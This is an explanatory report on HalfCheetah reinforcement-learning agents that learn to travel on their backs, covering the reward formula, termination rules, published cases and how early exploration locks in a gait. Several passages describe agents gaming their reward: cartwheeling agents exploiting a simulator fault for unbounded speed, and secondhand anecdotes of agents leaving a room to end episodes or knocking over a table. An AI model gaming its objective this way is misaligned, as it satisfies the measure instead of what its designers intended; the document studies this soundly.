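# HalfCheetah agents that run on their backs, and how gaits differ between training runs

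## The HalfCheetah task and how agents learn it

HalfCheetah is a standard test in reinforcement learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a simulated two-legged robot run forward as fast as possible. Some programs end up flipping the robot over and moving it forward on its back.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number, the reward, after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. On HalfCheetah, the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques. Not every agent ends up on its back. Researchers can train the same program twice on the same robot, changing only the random numbers it uses, and get very different scores. The gaits sometimes differ too, though far fewer people have checked for that.

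### The robot

The robot moves in a vertical plane. It can go forward or backward, rise and fall, and pitch over, but it cannot turn or topple sideways. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation for the version now in use, describes a robot with nine body parts and eight joints. The head does not move relative to the torso. The robot has one hind leg and one front leg, hence the name. Each leg has a thigh, a shin and a foot, and the agent controls the six joints that connect these parts to each other and to the torso. The MuJoCo physics simulator computes the robot's motion and its contacts with the ground.

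The agent reads 17 numbers every 0.05 seconds of simulated time. Eight are positions: the height of the torso, its pitch, and the angles of the six leg joints. The other nine are velocities, one for each of these and one for horizontal movement. The numbers exclude horizontal position by default, which encourages the agent to behave the same way anywhere on the track.

The pitch reading matters most for the rest of this report. Gymnasium lists it as the angle of the "front tip", while *FlowOpt Policy* (2026), a paper on planning motions that uses the same robot model, describes it more plainly as the pitch angle of the torso. It is near 0 when the cheetah stands on its feet and near π or −π radians after half a turn onto its back, so the agent's readings indicate when it is upside down. They don't include which part of the body is touching the ground, so the agent must work with heights,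 angles and speeds.

The agent outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, one per driven joint. These are motor commands, which the model multiplies by each joint's gear ratio to get a torque, though Gymnasium and many papers call the commands themselves torques.

Each attempt, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps (50 simulated seconds), and no posture ends it early. The cheetah starts each episode in nearly the same pose. The simulator adds a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to every position, which tilts the body by less than six degrees, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every velocity. The cheetah always starts roughly on its feet, so an agent that travels on its back has to get onto its back in every episode.

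### Where the task comes from

Gymnasium credits the design to Paweł Wawrzyński's work on a cat-like robot that learns to run. The name Half-Cheetah also comes from Wawrzyński. *Real-time reinforcement learning by sequential Actor–Critics and experience replay* reports a successful policy for "Half-Cheetah (a walking 6-degree-of-freedom robot)" after four hours of robot time, equivalent to 288 episodes of today's task.

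The robot became a common benchmark when Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, included it among the 31 tasks of rllab, a free software package. Their cheetah had the same six driven joints, but the agent received 20 numbers as input, including the coordinates of the centre of mass, and an episode lasted 500 steps. Zimmer, Boniface and Dutech (2016), in *Off-Policy Neural Fitted Actor-Critic*, used another version, which ran on a different physics engine. Scores from these versions cannot be compared directly with current ones, if only because a 500-step episode has half as many rewards to add up.

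OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of test environments, then adopted the task, and Gymnasium later succeeded Gym. The task has since gone from v0 to v5. Version 1 raised the episode limit to 1,000 steps, version 3 let users change settings such as the starting noise and the penalty for torque, and versions 2 and 4 mostly changed the software that connects to MuJoCo. Gym's *Half Cheetah* page gives the same starting noise and step limit as the current documentation.

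Researchers still use the task regularly. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) uses HalfCheetah-v5, a standard benchmark, to study how a trained agent organises its stride.

### Policy, return, run and seed

A policy is the function that turns what the agent observes into the torques it applies. For HalfCheetah, it is nearly always a neural network. Yasui and colleagues trained one that takes in the 17 numbers, passes them through two layers of 256 units and outputs six torques. It has about 72,000 adjustable weights, and learning to run means finding good values for them.

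The return, usually called an agent's score, is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Yasui and colleagues report an average return of about 9,668, or 9.67 per step. Because the reward is mostly speed in metres per second, their cheetah ran at roughly ten metres per second. But the return does not show posture. A slow upright run and a brisk shuffle on the back may both earn the same middling return, and only a video or the pitch readings will tell them apart.

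The learning algorithm usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards, which differs slightly from the score because a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. Duan and colleagues set γ at 0.99, as did Zimmer and colleagues for their cheetah. At 0.05 seconds per step, a reward five seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and one 25 seconds away for less than 1 per cent. The algorithm therefore evaluates each action mainly by the rewards in the next several seconds, although researchers report the score over the whole 50 seconds.

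A run is one complete training of one agent from scratch, and it contains many episodes. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, wrote that learning a MuJoCo task usually takes between 100,000 and 10 million steps. Duan and colleagues allowed most of their algorithms 500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 25 million steps in total.

A seed is the number that starts the program's random generators. The same seed produces the same stream of random numbers, and a new seed produces a new one. In a HalfCheetah run the seed determines:

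- the initial weights of the networks, before any learning;
- the random variation in the agent's actions as it explores;
- which stored experiences the algorithm draws for each update, if it stores any;
- the small variations in starting pose, provided the experimenter seeds the simulator as well.

It changes nothing else. The robot, the reward, the algorithm and all the algorithm's settings stay the same from one seed to the next.

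The starting pose has little effect on a finished policy. Yasui and colleagues tested a single trained policy over five episodes, each with a different starting pose, and its return varied by less than 1 per cent. Random numbers have more effect while the agent is still learning. Irpan describes a run on Reacher, a simulated two-segment arm, in which the initial weights happened to produce torques close to the maximum in one direction or the other. The arm spun fast from the start, and the agent never learned to stop it.

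That arm is an example of what researchers usually call a local optimum. Strictly, a local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although some quite different policy would earn more reward. Duan and colleagues name standing still and diving slowly forward as local optima for their walking and running robots. Researchers rarely prove that a policy is a local optimum, which would be hard to do with 72,000 weights. They infer it when a run stops improving well below what other runs achieve. But a run can also stall because the algorithm failed to find an improvement that was there.

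### The training loop

Most algorithms that people try on HalfCheetah repeat the same steps. The agent acts, and the program stores what happened, estimates how good the actions were, and adjusts the policy.

The agent follows its current policy with some randomness added so that it can discover better behavior. Each step produces a record of the observation s, the action a, the reward r and the next observation s′. Many algorithms keep these records in a large store called a replay buffer.

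The next job is to estimate value, because the reward for a single step is a poor guide. Bending the legs before a leap earns nothing at the time. So the program learns a function Q(s, a), the discounted sum of rewards to expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

A second network, the critic, learns this function by making its estimates consistent with each other. If the estimates are right, the value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. For each record, the program computes the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π is the policy, and adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and that target.

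The program then adjusts the policy, which is called the actor in this setup. It uses the critic to find the direction in which to change each torque to raise the estimated value, and shifts the policy's weights accordingly. The new policy collects the next records. As Irpan points out, the data therefore come from the current policy, so the critic learns most about the situations the agent already gets into.

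### The algorithms

NAF and DDPG both learn a value function from stored data, some of it collected by much older versions of the policy. NAF (normalized advantage function) trained the flipped cheetah that Irpan describes. It forces Q to have a single peak over the possible actions, so the network can output the best action directly and needs no separate actor. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) uses the actor and critic described above. Its policy always gives the same torques for the same observation, so the program adds noise to the torques to explore. TD3, which Yasui and colleagues used, is a more stable descendant of DDPG with two critics to guard against overestimates.

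Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) collect a batch of experience with the current policy, use it to improve that policy, and then discard the batch. The policy gives a probability distribution over torques, and the agent samples from it at each step. TRPO limits how far each update can move that distribution, because a large update based on a limited batch can ruin a working policy. PPO has the same aim but uses a simpler rule that removes the incentive for large changes.

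SAC, or soft actor-critic, reuses stored data but trains the agent to keep its actions varied as well as to earn reward. A setting called the temperature determines how much variety counts relative to reward. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes algorithms of this type as sensitive to the temperature, which researchers usually had to tune by hand for each task. The paper proposes an extension to SAC.

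Random search skips most of the loop. The program makes random changes to the policy's weights, runs whole episodes with each altered copy, and moves the weights towards the copies that earned the highest returns. Duan and colleagues tested one method of this kind, the cross-entropy method, which draws many sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution and then re-centres the distribution on the best of them. It has no critic and doesn't evaluate individual steps. Because the randomness is in the weights, which stay fixed for the whole episode, each altered copy behaves consistently, whereas the noise that DDPG adds to the torques changes from step to step.

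## Why the reward pays a cheetah lying on its back

At every step, HalfCheetah's reward is the robot's forward speed minus a charge for effort:

r = v − 0.1 × ‖a‖²

Here v is the horizontal velocity in metres per second, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the six motor commands. Neither quantity depends on which way up the robot is. A cheetah that moves on its back at 2 metres per second gets the same reward as one that runs on its feet at the same speed and with the same ‖a‖².

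### The formula and its history

The source code of HalfCheetah-v5, reprinted in a 2025 blog post titled *元强化学习算法* ("Meta-reinforcement learning algorithms"), confirms that nothing else enters the calculation. The program divides the change in the torso's horizontal position over each action by 0.05 seconds, then passes that velocity and the six commands to the reward function. The function never receives the torso's height or pitch, so it cannot reward one posture over another. Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah*, the documentation for a variant that reports each part of the reward separately, lists only running forward and the control cost.

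Each step's velocity is a distance divided by a fixed time, so when the program adds up the velocities over an episode, all the intermediate positions cancel. The return is therefore

R = 20 × (metres travelled forward) − 0.1 × (sum of ‖a‖² over all steps)

Every metre is worth 20 points, however the robot covers it.

The formula has hardly changed since 2016, when Duan and colleagues' version had the same two terms but a weight of 0.05 on effort instead of 0.1. Edwards (2021), in *Source code for autompc.benchmarks.halfcheetah*, rebuilt the reward of Gym's version 2 for a control library, with the 0.1 weight. Gymnasium gives the same weights for versions 4 and 5, and its version history lists no change to the formula. The version 5 code subtracts the position before each step from the position after it, so forward movement is rewarded. The version 4 page also describes the reward as positive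 when the cheetah runs forward, although the formula printed there reverses the subtraction, which would reward backward movement. Users can change both weights, so scores from a paper with unusual settings may be on a slightly different scale.

It is less clear whether the original reward accounted for posture. In *Autoreferat*, a Polish summary of his research, Wawrzyński describes the task as running forward as fast as possible but gives no reward formula. In a general description of reinforcement learning, he mentions that an episode can end because the agent caused an emergency, but he doesn't say whether a half-cheetah on its back counted as one.

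### What different movements earn

Each of the six commands lies between −1 and 1, so their squares add up to at most 6, and the control cost is at most 0.6 per step. A flipped cheetah using full torque on every joint therefore gets a positive reward whenever it moves forward faster than 0.6 metres per second. If the squares add up to 3, half the maximum, it only needs to move faster than 0.3 metres per second.

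The following figures are illustrative, not measurements. They assume that the robot keeps up a constant speed and effort for all 1,000 steps.

| Behaviour | Velocity (m/s) | Squared action | Reward per step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running forward upright | 10 | 3 | 9.7 | 9,700 |
| Moving forward on its back | 2 | 3 | 1.7 | 1,700 |
| Keeping still, in any posture, with no torque | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
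| Thrashing on the spot at full torque | 0 | 6 | −0.6 | −600 |
| Running backward upright | −2 | 3 | −2.3 | −2,300 |

An agent that has so far only thrashed about or stood still gains a lot by moving forward on its back, and each extra half metre per second adds another 500 points. The upright runner in this example still earns more than five times as much as the flipped one, even though the reward has no posture term.

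The cheetah has to turn over in every episode before it can collect any of this reward, but turning over loses it few points. Suppose the flip takes a full second, with every motor at full torque and no forward progress. The cheetah then loses 0.6 points on each of 20 steps, or 12 points in total. At 1.7 points a step, it recovers them in just over seven steps, less than half a second. If it tumbles forward during the flip, the progress may make up for the loss, because half a metre is worth 10 points.

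A return of 1,700 is low but would not look absurd in a table of results. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, trained DDPG on the Gym version of the task with 20 seeds for each setting. At the end of training, the average return was 3,596 with noise added to the torques and 4,961 with noise added to the policy's weights. A search for varied behaviour that didn't use the reward to choose what to try averaged 2,105. These averages don't show the posture of any of the cheetahs.

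Falling can still reduce the reward, but only by slowing the cheetah down. Colas and colleagues found that a cheetah running too fast might fall, and that its performance then dropped suddenly even though its policy was close to the best available. A fast upright runner can lose thousands of points this way, while an agent that can't yet run loses almost nothing.

Researchers who want a particular posture have to add it to the reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) describes three reward functions, each of which encourages the cheetah to keep its torso near a chosen height: about 0.5 for crawling, 0.6 for normal running and 0.7 for upright running. *FlowOpt Policy* instead adds penalties for flipping and for a low torso.

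### A fall does not end the episode

In Gymnasium, "The Half Cheetah never terminates", so a cheetah that lands on its back in the first second can still earn reward in that position for the remaining 49 seconds of the episode.

Duan and colleagues specify seven locomotion robots, and for five of them the episode ends if the robot goes outside a height or pitch limit. The two exceptions are the half-cheetah and the swimmer, a chain of three links that pushes itself through a simulated fluid. The swimmer hardly needs a limit, since Duan and colleagues call it the simplest of the group because it can recover from any position, "unlike other robots which may fall down or flip over". The half-cheetah can fall down or flip over, but its episode continues when it does.

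Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker2d, a two-legged one, make the clearest comparison because they also move in a vertical plane. In Duan and colleagues' version, the hopper earns a bonus of 1 point for every step it stays alive, and its episode ends when its body drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. (The paper prints "less than 0.2 radians", which must be a mistake because it would end the episode whenever the hopper stood up straight.) The walker's episode ends when its body leaves the height range 0.8 to 2.0 or tilts by more than 1 radian, about 57 degrees. The walker gets no bonus for staying alive in that version, but Gym's Walker2d has one.

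Gym's code for Hopper, reproduced in *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020), checks at each step whether the robot is "healthy" and ends the episode if it isn't. The code also adds a healthy reward to the reward for speed. Before version 5, some of Gym's robots received the healthy reward even on steps when they were unhealthy. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation's announcement of that version, reports that giving the reward only to healthy robots made learning faster.

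The termination rule matters because the critic's usual target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), includes the value of the next state. When a fall ends the episode, the target is r alone. With γ at 0.99, a hopper that could have stood still with almost no effort, collecting its bonus of 1 point a step, loses a discounted total of about 100 points by falling (1 ÷ (1 − 0.99)).

When HalfCheetah falls, the target keeps its second half, so the critic still estimates the future reward the robot can collect on its back. If the current policy moves the robot forward for a steady 1.7 points a step, the correct estimate is about 170. Running upright at 9.7 points a step would be worth about 970, but the critic can only learn that figure once the policy can run. Under the walker's tilt limit, the episode would end less than a third of the way through the cheetah's half turn onto its back.

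The same difference appears in a version of these tasks for another simulator. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) gives HalfCheetah the usual speed and effort terms and no early termination. It adds terms for height and body angle to Hopper's reward.

### On its back and facing backward

HalfCheetah can rotate only in pitch, the forward or backward tumble of a somersault. Unlike a real cat, it can't roll onto its back and keep its head pointing the same way, or turn around on its feet without going upside down.

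An upright cheetah's head points right, the direction that earns reward. Half a turn within the plane puts the cheetah on its back with its head pointing left. The horizontal component of the head's direction and the vertical component of the back's direction are both cos θ, where θ is the pitch angle, so neither can change without the other. Both equal 1 when the cheetah is upright and −1 after a half turn. "On its back" and "facing backward" therefore describe the same posture, and a flipped cheetah that moves right is travelling hind end first.

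This makes a phrase such as "the cheetah runs backwards" ambiguous. It could describe a flipped cheetah that moves right, hind end first, and earns reward, or an upright cheetah that moves left, also hind end first, and loses reward at every step. A flipped cheetah that moves left travels head first but also loses reward, because the reward depends on the direction of travel along the track, not on which end leads.

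Some researchers train the cheetah to move left. The code in *元强化学习算法* includes a variant that rewards movement in a randomly chosen direction, for research on agents that adapt quickly to new tasks. When that direction is left, an upright cheetah has to travel hind end first, while a flipped one can go head first. This variant has no posture term or early termination either.

Researchers who use pitch to detect flipped gaits need to account for full turns, because the HalfCheetah-v5 code copies the joint angle into the agent's observations without resetting it after each turn. A cheetah that somersaults once and lands on its feet has a pitch of about 6.28 or −6.28 radians, not 0, and after three somersaults in the same direction its pitch is nearly 19 or −19. The policy therefore receives different numbers for the same posture, some of which it may rarely have met in training. A rule that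 counted every pitch above 1.57 radians, a quarter turn, as upside down would also misclassify the upright cheetah at 6.28 radians. The cosine of the pitch avoids this problem because it is close to 1 when the body is upright and close to −1 when it is flipped, regardless of earlier turns.

The physics also has to let the cheetah's back make contact with the ground. In the version from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of test tasks, every part of the body can touch the ground with the same friction by default, according to a model file on the machine-learning site Hugging Face. The torso and head can therefore support and drag the robot just as the feet can. The pitch joint has no limit, so the body can turn over completely. Gym uses a separate model file, but its cheetahs could hardly travel on their backs unless their torsos also made contact with the floor.

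## Who reported flipped cheetahs, and what they saw

Only a handful of people have described flipped cheetahs from their own experiments, and they saw several different movements.

### The first reports, 2017 and 2018

The earliest clear description is in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, from June 2017. To compare ways of adding randomness during training, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues trained DDPG agents on several of Gym's robots for one million steps each, which is 1,000 episodes of HalfCheetah. In three of their four settings, the HalfCheetah agents soon settled into a local optimum in which they turned over and wiggled forward upside down. Agents in the fourth setting, which used parameter noise (random changes to the policy's weights), started similarly but later found something better.

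One of the three settings that got stuck had no exploration noise, so random changes to the torques can't be the only reason cheetahs flip over.

Plappert and colleagues also published scores. They tested the agent every 10,000 steps over 20 episodes with the noise switched off, and plotted the median return. They used three seeds per setting for their Atari video games, but give no number alongside the HalfCheetah results. The median can't show how many runs flipped, because it would stay low if the agent wiggled along on its back in most runs of a setting and ran upright in one. They describe the posture in one sentence and don't say how they identified it.

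Irpan's example followed eight months later, in the blog post of 14 February 2018, which includes a video of an agent that learned HalfCheetah with NAF. Irpan describes the agent doing a backflip and then moving forward on its back. Irpan presented the video as an example of a bad local optimum and guessed how training had led there. The post gives no score, seed or number of training steps for this agent, and Irpan doesn't say how many other runs looked the same. Irpan also doesn't say who trained the agent, but the comment that it "definitely isn't what I wanted the robot to do" suggests that Irpan did.

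Other stories in the post rest on weaker evidence than the description of the cheetah, which anyone can check against the video. Irpan heard from colleagues about an agent that learned to walk out of a room to end the episode early, a simulated arm that knocked over a table and so moved its target closer, and a simulated hand that threw a hammer at a nail. Irpan calls these "secondhand accounts" and had not seen a video of any of them.

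In June 2018 Irpan added a note asking people who wanted to cite an example to cite the paper it came from. This is difficult for the cheetah because Irpan names the algorithm behind the video but no source paper. The closest report in a paper is the remark by Plappert and colleagues, but they used a different algorithm and were describing their own agents.

In February 2018, the month of Irpan's post, Colas and colleagues mentioned cheetahs that fell because they were running too fast. Their remark doesn't describe a cheetah that learned to travel upside down.

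### Planners and somersaults

Several later reports involve planners, which don't use a trained policy network. At each step, a planner uses a model of the robot to predict where many sequences of motor commands would lead. It carries out the first command of the most promising sequence, then plans again.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced a planner called PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. It uses five neural networks, trained on experience, to predict how the robot will move, and selects action sequences with high predicted rewards. HalfCheetah was one of its four test tasks. The paper doesn't mention flipped cheetahs, but its learning curves could hardly have revealed any. The curves show the highest reward reached so far, averaged over 10 experiments, so they never go down.

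*Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) gives a clearer report of flipping. The researchers controlled the cheetah with MPPI, a planner that tries many random sequences of commands and averages them, giving more weight to those with better predicted results. Under this planner, the cheetah "would tend to turn upside down as its speed increases". The researchers gave the body's tilt more weight in the reward and ended the attempt when the cheetah tipped more than 90 degrees in either direction. They don't say how often it had turned over or whether it kept moving afterwards.

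This flip differs from the ones in the 2017 and 2018 reports. MPPI replans at every step and has no policy network to train, so the flip can't have been a habit left over from early training. The cheetah also turned over as it sped up, whereas the DDPG agents settled on their backs before they had learned to run well.

Also in October 2020, *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* showed cheetahs doing forward flips, backflips and triple backflips. The algorithm rewards an agent for learning a collection of behaviours that can be told apart by where they lead, rather than for running, and somersaults suit that purpose well. Each attempt lasted 100 steps, or five simulated seconds, and the agent could choose from only five levels of command for each motor. The experiment shows that the robot is strong enough to turn over three times within five seconds, but it doesn't show how often the ordinary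 running reward produces flips.

### Cartwheels that beat running

In February 2021, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues reported cartwheeling cheetahs in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They used a program to search for better values of PETS settings, such as the learning rate and how far ahead the planner looks. The agents were rewarded for forward speed. Most of the successful ones ran, but a few learned what the paper calls a "rolling gait", in which the cheetah cartwheels continually and goes much faster than it could by running. The researchers supplied a video.

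With one tuning method, the best five agents averaged a return of around 50,000. Under the standard reward, that requires the cheetah to average at least 50 metres per second for 50 seconds, while a good upright runner manages about 10 metres per second. Some of this speed may not have come from the gait, because the agents had found a fault in the simulation that let their speed grow without limit. Some runs stopped with a numerical overflow, which happens when numbers become too large for the program to handle.

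The tuning method affected which gait appeared. Population-based training, the method behind the 50,000 figure, trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes the copies' settings. A variant also returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped sharply. With this variant, the whole population learned to run fast. When it tuned the planner's settings, most agents finished with a return of around 10,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the variant removed agents that stumbled or fell, and that a cheetah has to fall before it can learn to roll.

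PETS may also suit cartwheels because of how it encodes angles, though nobody seems to have tested this. Chua and colleagues give their networks the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself. The networks therefore get the same angle inputs for an upright cheetah however many times it has rolled over, whereas the usual HalfCheetah policy gets a different angle after each roll.

### Walking on the head

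*Mujoco Demo*, a report on the run-tracking website Weights & Biases, compares DDPG, TD3 and PPO on HalfCheetah-v2. The PPO agent walked on the cheetah's head and reached a return of about 1,700. The author blames this gait for PPO doing worse than the other two algorithms. The page has a video panel and a set of six runs. It is dated 21 July with no year, but it must be from 2018 or later because it includes TD3.

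This short report ties a score to a particular gait, which allows a rough estimate of speed. Each metre adds 20 points and the penalty for effort is at most 600 points, so a cheetah with a return of 1,700 covered between 85 and 115 metres, at an average of 1.7 to 2.3 metres per second.

A cheetah walking on its head could be almost fully upside down, with its back near the floor, or standing on its nose with its hind end in the air. The pitch readings would distinguish these postures, but the report doesn't include them.

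### Guards against flipping, 2022 to 2026

The more recent sources mostly describe precautions, which show that researchers expect the cheetah to turn over. They don't report a new case of an agent that learned to travel on its back.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) studies agents that must decide when to request a reset from a human. Its cheetah has to match a target speed that changes every 500 steps, and its motor commands are five times stronger than usual. The researchers label a state "irreversible" if the cheetah has tipped more than 120 degrees, and a reset puts it back on its feet. This label suits an experiment about getting stuck, but the somersaults and cartwheels show that a cheetah can return to its feet if it is already turning fast enough, though getting up from rest may be much harder.

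Lonelyguyse1 published *SAC HalfCheetah-v5*, an agent trained with software released in 2025, on Hugging Face. The training code includes an "anti-flip reward guard", which penalises extreme body angles and a low torso. It also ends the episode when the cheetah clearly falls or starts sliding on its belly, which Lonelyguyse1 calls an exploit. With this guard, a single run of 300,000 steps produced an upright runner with a return of 7,032 in its one test episode. The largest body angle in that episode was 0.269 radians, or about 15 degrees, which rules out a flipped gait. Lonelyguyse1 also published videos from before and after training, but no run without the guard for comparison, so the agent might have stayed upright anyway.

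In November 2026, *FlowOpt Policy* still penalized flipping in the objective of its cheetah planner. It left the body of the standard Gym robot unchanged and tested the planner over only five simulated seconds at a time.

### How the stories get mixed up

These reports are easy to confuse, partly because people use similar words for different movements. The agent Irpan describes apparently flips once in each episode and then stays on its back. Irpan writes that the policy is "backflipping consistently", which could suggest repeated somersaults, but the next words describe it moving forward while lying on its back.

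| Movement | Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving along on the back | Plappert and colleagues | DDPG | Lower returns than with parameter noise |
| Moving along on the back | Irpan | NAF | No score |
| Walking on the head | *Mujoco Demo* | PPO | About 1,700, below DDPG and TD3 |
| Continual cartwheels | Zhang and colleagues | Tuned PETS | Far above upright running |

The difference in score matters most when people use the cheetah to make a point about reinforcement learning. A cheetah stuck on its back earns less reward than it could, so its training has failed even as measured by reward. The cartwheeling cheetah earns more than one that runs, so by the same measure it has found a better solution.

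Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the 2021 paper, returned to the cartwheel in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a post about a reasoning language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The post introduces the cheetah as some of Lambert's early work and uses it to illustrate over-optimization, which happens when a learning program is powerful enough to exploit weaknesses in its environment or reward.

Towards AI's *OpenAI's o3*, a reworded copy of the post, calls it "one of the most notable examples" and drops the personal connection. It says that tuning produced a cartwheeling cheetah when the goal was to learn to run, but omits that only a few of the agents cartwheeled and that the simulator was breaking down at the highest speeds. Someone who remembered Irpan's video could easily assume that this was the same cheetah.

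### How often it happens

Cheetahs have learned to travel on their backs under both DDPG and NAF, and one walked on its head under PPO. Unlike DDPG and NAF, PPO doesn't reuse old data, so flipped gaits aren't confined to one family of algorithms. None of the reports gives the share of runs that end in a flipped gait.

Plappert and colleagues come closest to reporting how often agents flip, since they describe flipping as the usual outcome of three settings, but they don't count the runs. Zhang and colleagues trained many agents, but population-based training copies successful agents, along with their settings and stored data. Several cartwheeling agents could therefore descend from one that discovered cartwheeling, and counting each as a separate discovery would exaggerate how often it happens.

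The number of published cases also may not reflect how often cheetahs flip. A cheetah wriggling along on its back is funny, and Irpan calls the clip "one of my favorite videos", so people may share flipped cheetahs more readily than ordinary slow ones. But Irpan also points out that negative results are harder to write about. A researcher who gets a low score may change a setting and start again without watching the robot.

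A useful estimate of how often cheetahs flip would require independent runs with the same settings and a record of the cheetah's pitch under each finished policy. Even the 20 seeds per setting that Colas and colleagues used would leave a lot of uncertainty. If none of the 20 cheetahs flipped, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

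## How early exploration fixes a gait

An upright cheetah can earn several times as much as one on its back, and it starts every episode on its feet. An agent that finishes training with a flipped gait has therefore passed up something better that was within reach from the start. Irpan suggested how this could happen in five steps:

1. While exploring at random, the agent finds that falling forward earns more than standing still.
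2. It does this often enough that it starts falling forward every time.
3. It then finds that a single burst of force produces a backflip, which earns slightly more.
4. It repeats the backflip until that becomes a habit too.
5. Now on its back in every episode, it learns to move forward from there, because that is easier than learning to get up and run.

Irpan called this a "best guess". The video shows only the finished behaviour, so it can't confirm the earlier steps. To check them, a researcher would have to save copies of the policy throughout training and record the cheetah's pitch and motor commands in every episode.

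### Checking the five steps

If the first step in this explanation is right, the earliest episodes in which the cheetah falls forward should score higher than those in which it stays put. The gain would be small, since moving forward half a metre earns 10 points, while the effort penalty for uniformly random commands is about 200 points an episode. But that penalty hardly changes from one random episode to the next, so a difference of 10 points could still stand out.

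Some agents flipped onto their backs even though Plappert and colleagues trained them without exploration noise. Their first falls must have come from the untrained network's commands or from changes the algorithm made as it learned.

The second and fourth steps both describe a habit forming. A researcher could test each checkpoint with the noise switched off and count how often the cheetah falls forward and how often it backflips. Both shares should rise towards 100 per cent, falling forward first. This would show that the habits formed, but not that they were hard to break. To test that, the researcher could continue training from several checkpoints, using several new seeds for each. If the runs continued from before the backflip became a habit end with a mixture of gaits, and nearly all the runs continued from afterwards end on their backs, the gait became fixed between those checkpoints.

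The pitch readings would test Irpan's third step. A forward fall tips the head down, whereas a backflip throws it up and back, so the body should reverse its rotation after a brief burst of large commands. Some cheetahs might tumble forward onto their backs in one movement, skipping the third step. Episodes with a backflip should also earn more than other episodes from the same checkpoint. If they earned less, the agent may have adopted the backflip because its critic overestimated the backflip's value, not because of the reward.

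Irpan was least certain about the fifth step, asking which of the two skills would be easier to learn and adding, "I would guess the latter." An experiment could test this by starting every episode with the cheetah on its back. One group of agents would get the usual reward, and another would be rewarded only for getting to its feet. If the second group learned quickly, difficulty in getting up couldn't explain why flipped cheetahs stay on their backs, although they would still have to learn to run.

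Plappert and colleagues' observations broadly fit this account, because their agents settled on their backs early. The researchers don't mention whether the cheetahs first went through a stage of falling forward.

### Standing still and diving forward

An agent can get stuck before it reaches a backflip. Duan and colleagues named two early local optima, staying at the starting point and diving slowly forward, that appear while a robot can't yet travel far without falling. They blamed the penalties for large torques and for falling over. The half-cheetah is penalized for large torques but not directly for falling.

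Early in training, the torque penalty is enough to make standing still score better than acting randomly. On Duan and colleagues' half-cheetah, random actions earned an average return of −90.8, while a motionless robot earns 0, so an agent can gain about 90 points by learning to stay still.

Two of their algorithms may have learned little beyond saving effort. Reward-weighted regression and relative entropy policy search averaged returns of 37.6 and 34.5 over all of training, or less than 0.1 per step, while TRPO averaged 1,914. Reward-weighted regression improved quickly at first and then slowed sharply. This would be consistent with learning to save effort and then stalling, but the scores don't show what the cheetahs were doing.

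Standing still is a local optimum that is easy to escape, however, because the penalty depends on the square of each command and is therefore very small for gentle movements. Under the current reward, setting all six commands to 0.1 loses 6 points over a full episode, and the cheetah recovers them by moving 30 centimetres.

Duan and colleagues saw diving in other robots, such as the two-legged walker. When trained with REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method, these robots jumped forward and fell over instead of learning a stable walk. The half-cheetah's episode continues after a fall, so its dive can be the start of a flipped gait.

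### What lock-in means

Lock-in is the process by which behaviour found early shapes the later data, so that training keeps refining it. To state this more precisely, let π₀ be the policy before training, πₖ the policy after k updates, and π_K the final policy. The flipped gait is locked in after update k if

P(π_K is upright | πₖ is flipped) ≤ ε

where ε is a small probability, such as 5 per cent. The experiment with copied checkpoints would estimate this probability directly.

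Whether a policy is a local optimum depends on the task and the network. Lock-in also depends on the learning algorithm, the exploration noise and the amount of training left. An agent could stay locked into a flipped gait under one algorithm but abandon the same gait under another.

DDPG's update rule shows how lock-in can happen. The algorithm draws a batch of B stored states s₁, …, s_B and changes the policy's weights θ in the direction

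Σᵢ ∇ₐQ(sᵢ, a) · ∇_θ π(sᵢ), with the first factor evaluated at a = π(sᵢ)

This is the deterministic policy gradient, as Duan and colleagues give it for DDPG. The first factor measures how the critic's value estimate would change if the agent altered each motor command slightly. The second measures how the policy's weights affect those commands. Multiplying them gives the change in weights that should raise the estimated value.

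The sum contains only states in the replay buffer, so if the cheetah has never been in mid-stride on its feet, no term in the sum covers that situation. The algorithm also measures the slope only at the action the policy already takes. If a small change to that action makes things worse and only a large one makes them better, the slope points away from the improvement.

The critic is similarly limited. Its training data covers only commands close to those of the current policy or of earlier policies whose data is still in the buffer, so its estimates for other commands are extrapolations.

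The update can still change what the agent does in unfamiliar states, because the same weights determine its actions everywhere. Such a change might help by luck, but the algorithm has no data from those states, so it reliably improves actions only in and near the states the agent visits.

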